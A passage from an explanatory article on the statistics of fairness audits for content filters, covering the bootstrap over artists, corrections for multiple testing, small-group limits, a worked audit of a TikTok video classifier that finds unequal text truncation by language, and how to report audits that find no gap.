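Going from 10 to 50 songs per artist nearly quadruples the number of songs an audit needs but reduces the number of artists by only 28. With a correlation of 0.2, the audit would need at least 87 artists per group, however many songs each had released. At that correlation, the 1,259 reggaeton songs by 12 artists that Sticco studied would carry about as much information on a filter's error rate as 58 unrelated songs.

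The auditor can estimate the correlation from a pilot, or avoid relying on a single figure by using the bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by resampling the data:

1. From each group, draw artists at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original sample. Some artists will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Include all the songs of each artist drawn, and calculate the gap.
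3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times.
4. Sort the results and discard the lowest and highest 2.5 percent. The remaining range is an approximate 95 percent confidence interval, meaning a range that would contain the true gap in about 95 of 100 such audits.

For each bootstrap sample, the auditor should draw artists with all their songs, or whole television series. Drawing songs one at a time would treat an artist's songs as unrelated and make the interval too narrow. Proebsting and colleagues used 1,000 bootstrap samples. If they drew synopses individually, their intervals for television are too narrow. The bootstrap also becomes unreliable with only a dozen or so artists, because so few cannot represent the variety in a genre.

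Counterfactual pairs can also be clustered when many of them come from one template. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models for unfairness, applies a design effect to account for this clustering.

### Testing many groups at once

The regressions by Proebsting and colleagues covered nine identities and six outputs from the five services, which makes 54 tests. Even if there were no gaps, 54 tests at the 5 percent level would produce 54 × 0.05 = 2.7 false alarms on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 94 percent, so an auditor who reported only the most striking result would almost always report a gap that didn't exist.

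The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 54 tests, each p-value must be below 0.05 ÷ 54, or about 0.0009. To keep 80 percent power to detect a difference between rates of 5 and 10 percent, the auditor would need roughly 960 acceptable works per group instead of 435.

Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni and misses fewer gaps. The auditor sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 54, the next with 0.05 ÷ 53 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. With three tests and p-values of 0.001, 0.02 and 0.04, all three results are significant under Holm's method, but only the first is under Bonferroni.

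Chance cannot explain the published regression results, because 51 of the 54 were significant at the 5 percent level and 49 at the 0.5 percent level. But in 14 of those 51, texts about the group received fewer wrong flags or lower scores. With more than half a million texts, even tiny differences are statistically significant. Google's service scored acceptable texts about men 0.0077 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference that would hardly ever change a decision. Clustering may also have made some p-values too small.

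Strict corrections require more works when an auditor examines combinations such as older Black women. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) offer a less demanding rule for finding groups that a system treats badly. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported gaps that are not real. They tested COMPAS, a system that predicts whether US defendants will reoffend, on 6,781 people in 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. They flagged groups with false positive rates more than 5 points above average and limited the false discovery rate to 10 percent. They require a stricter guarantee covering all groups at once before declaring that a system treats groups acceptably, because they consider a false assurance of fairness worse than a false alarm.

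An auditor can also run fewer tests. *Qistas* pools all the pairs for one type of question when it tests its main hypotheses. It reports results for single subject areas, which have 30 to 40 pairs each, without a significance test, and its software labels anything below 25 pairs "insufficient sample". For refusals, it raised the number of pairs from 30 to 50, but even 50 can reveal only strong asymmetries. Detecting a three-to-one split takes about 30 discordant pairs, which would be 60 percent of the 50.

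### When 790 clips shrink to 12

Some groups are too small for any test to be useful. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculate how extreme a small group's result must be to be significant. If a system gives 30 percent of all people an unfavourable outcome, at least six people in a group of ten must receive one for the excess to be significant. If the overall rate is 50 percent, at least nine must. They also split the COMPAS data at random 20 times. For one small group, a fixed limit of 10 points indicated unfairness in about half of the splits, while their test consistently found too little evidence.

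In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, Subasi and Chudziak (2026) met this problem when they audited MTikGuard, a published classifier for TikTok videos. It combines video frames with speech and on-screen text, and labels each clip as safe, adult, harmful or related to suicide. The original training table was not public, so they rebuilt the system from its description and the released code. They compared the rebuilt system's errors by language on 790 test clips.

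Only 200 of the clips in the test set were safe, and only these counted towards the false positive rates, following the method of Singh and colleagues. The sample for those rates was therefore smaller than the size of the test set suggested.

| Language | All clips | Safe clips | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 482 | 142 | 14 | 9.9% | 6.0% to 15.9% |
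| English | 234 | 46 | 4 | 8.7% | 3.4% to 20.3% |
| Not identified | 74 | 12 | 2 | 16.7% | 4.7% to 44.8% |

The largest gap, 8 points, was between English clips and clips whose language the software could not identify. It was based on six wrong flags and had a p-value of 0.59. None of the six comparisons of false positive and false negative rates was significant, with or without Holm's correction. For the comparison with the 46 English clips to have 80 percent power, the filter would have had to flag 45 to 50 percent of the safe clips in an unidentified language. If the observed rates were the true ones, a reliable test would need about 270 safe clips per group. Only 12 of the 74 clips in an unidentified language were safe, so an auditor would have to collect nearly 1,700 such clips to get 270 safe ones.

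Subasi and Chudziak also looked for differences earlier in the system, where they could include every clip, safe or not. MTikGuard passes only the first 64 word pieces of a clip's text to its text model. This limit is the same for every language, but the program that splits the text produced 6.9 percent more pieces per character for Vietnamese than for English.

| Measure | Vietnamese | English | p-value after Holm's correction |
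|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of text kept | 57.4% | 76.2% | 0.042 |
| Pieces per character | 6.9% higher | – | 0.001 |

The shares of clips that lost any text, 66.8 and 62.0 percent, did not differ significantly, and neither did the amount of text before the cut. An auditor who looked only at the filter's decisions would have missed the unequal truncation.

They also tested whether the system's internal representations revealed a clip's language group. A simple classifier could predict the group from the text model's output, scoring 0.71 against 0.30 for shuffled labels, but it did no better than chance with the video model's output. The text result is weak evidence of unfairness, since a model that reads Vietnamese and English text will naturally represent them differently. Removing the video erased the gap in false positives, but only because the filter then flagged every clip.

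The truncation result is more useful, but it doesn't explain the 8-point gap, because it compares Vietnamese with English clips, whose false positive rates differed by only 1.2 points. Subasi and Chudziak did not retrain the system with a higher limit, so they could not tell whether losing more text changed any decision. Still, the result gives the operator something specific to fix and test. An auditor of songs in several languages can make the same check without any flags by measuring how much of each lyric fits within the filter's limit.

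### How to report that no gap was found

A non-significant result can mean either that the filter treats the groups alike or that the audit was too small to detect a difference. Mahomed and colleagues avoided confusing the two when they called their identity results inconclusive.

When an audit finds no gap between groups, the confidence interval usually shows whether the gap is really small or the audit used too few works to tell. Suppose two audits each find false positive rates of 10 percent in both groups. With 60 acceptable works per group, the 95 percent interval for the gap runs from about −11 to 11 points, so the filter could still be flagging one group's works far more often. With 2,000 per group, it runs from about −2 to 2 points, which rules out a large gap.

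Confidence intervals also matter for the four-fifths rule. In *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning*, Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2018) used loan data from a German bank and found a ratio of 0.77 between applicants of different origins. This is below the limit of 0.80, but the interval ran from 0.68 to 0.87, so they concluded that the data could not establish discrimination. For the same reason, the data could not establish that the bank met the rule.

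An auditor should also state the smallest gap that the audit had a good chance of detecting. Power calculated from the observed gap is less helpful because it largely repeats the p-value. Subasi and Chudziak put this power at about 11 percent for their 8-point gap, but readers can learn more about what the audit could have missed from the 45 to 50 percent rate needed for a reliable test.

To claim that a filter is fair, the auditor has to reverse the usual test, which Singh and colleagues suggest as an option for companies auditing their own systems. The auditor first decides how large a gap to tolerate, then assumes that the real gap is larger and looks for evidence against that assumption. If the filter wrongly flags 10 percent of each group's acceptable works, the auditor needs about 565 such works per group to have an 80 percent chance of showing that group B's rate is less than 5 points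 higher than group A's.

For the 150 matched pairs of songs, an honest report might read: "The filter flagged only the hip-hop song in 12 pairs and only the country song in 6, a gap of 4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −1.5 to 9.5). The audit could reliably detect only gaps of about 8 points or more, so it neither establishes nor rules out a difference."
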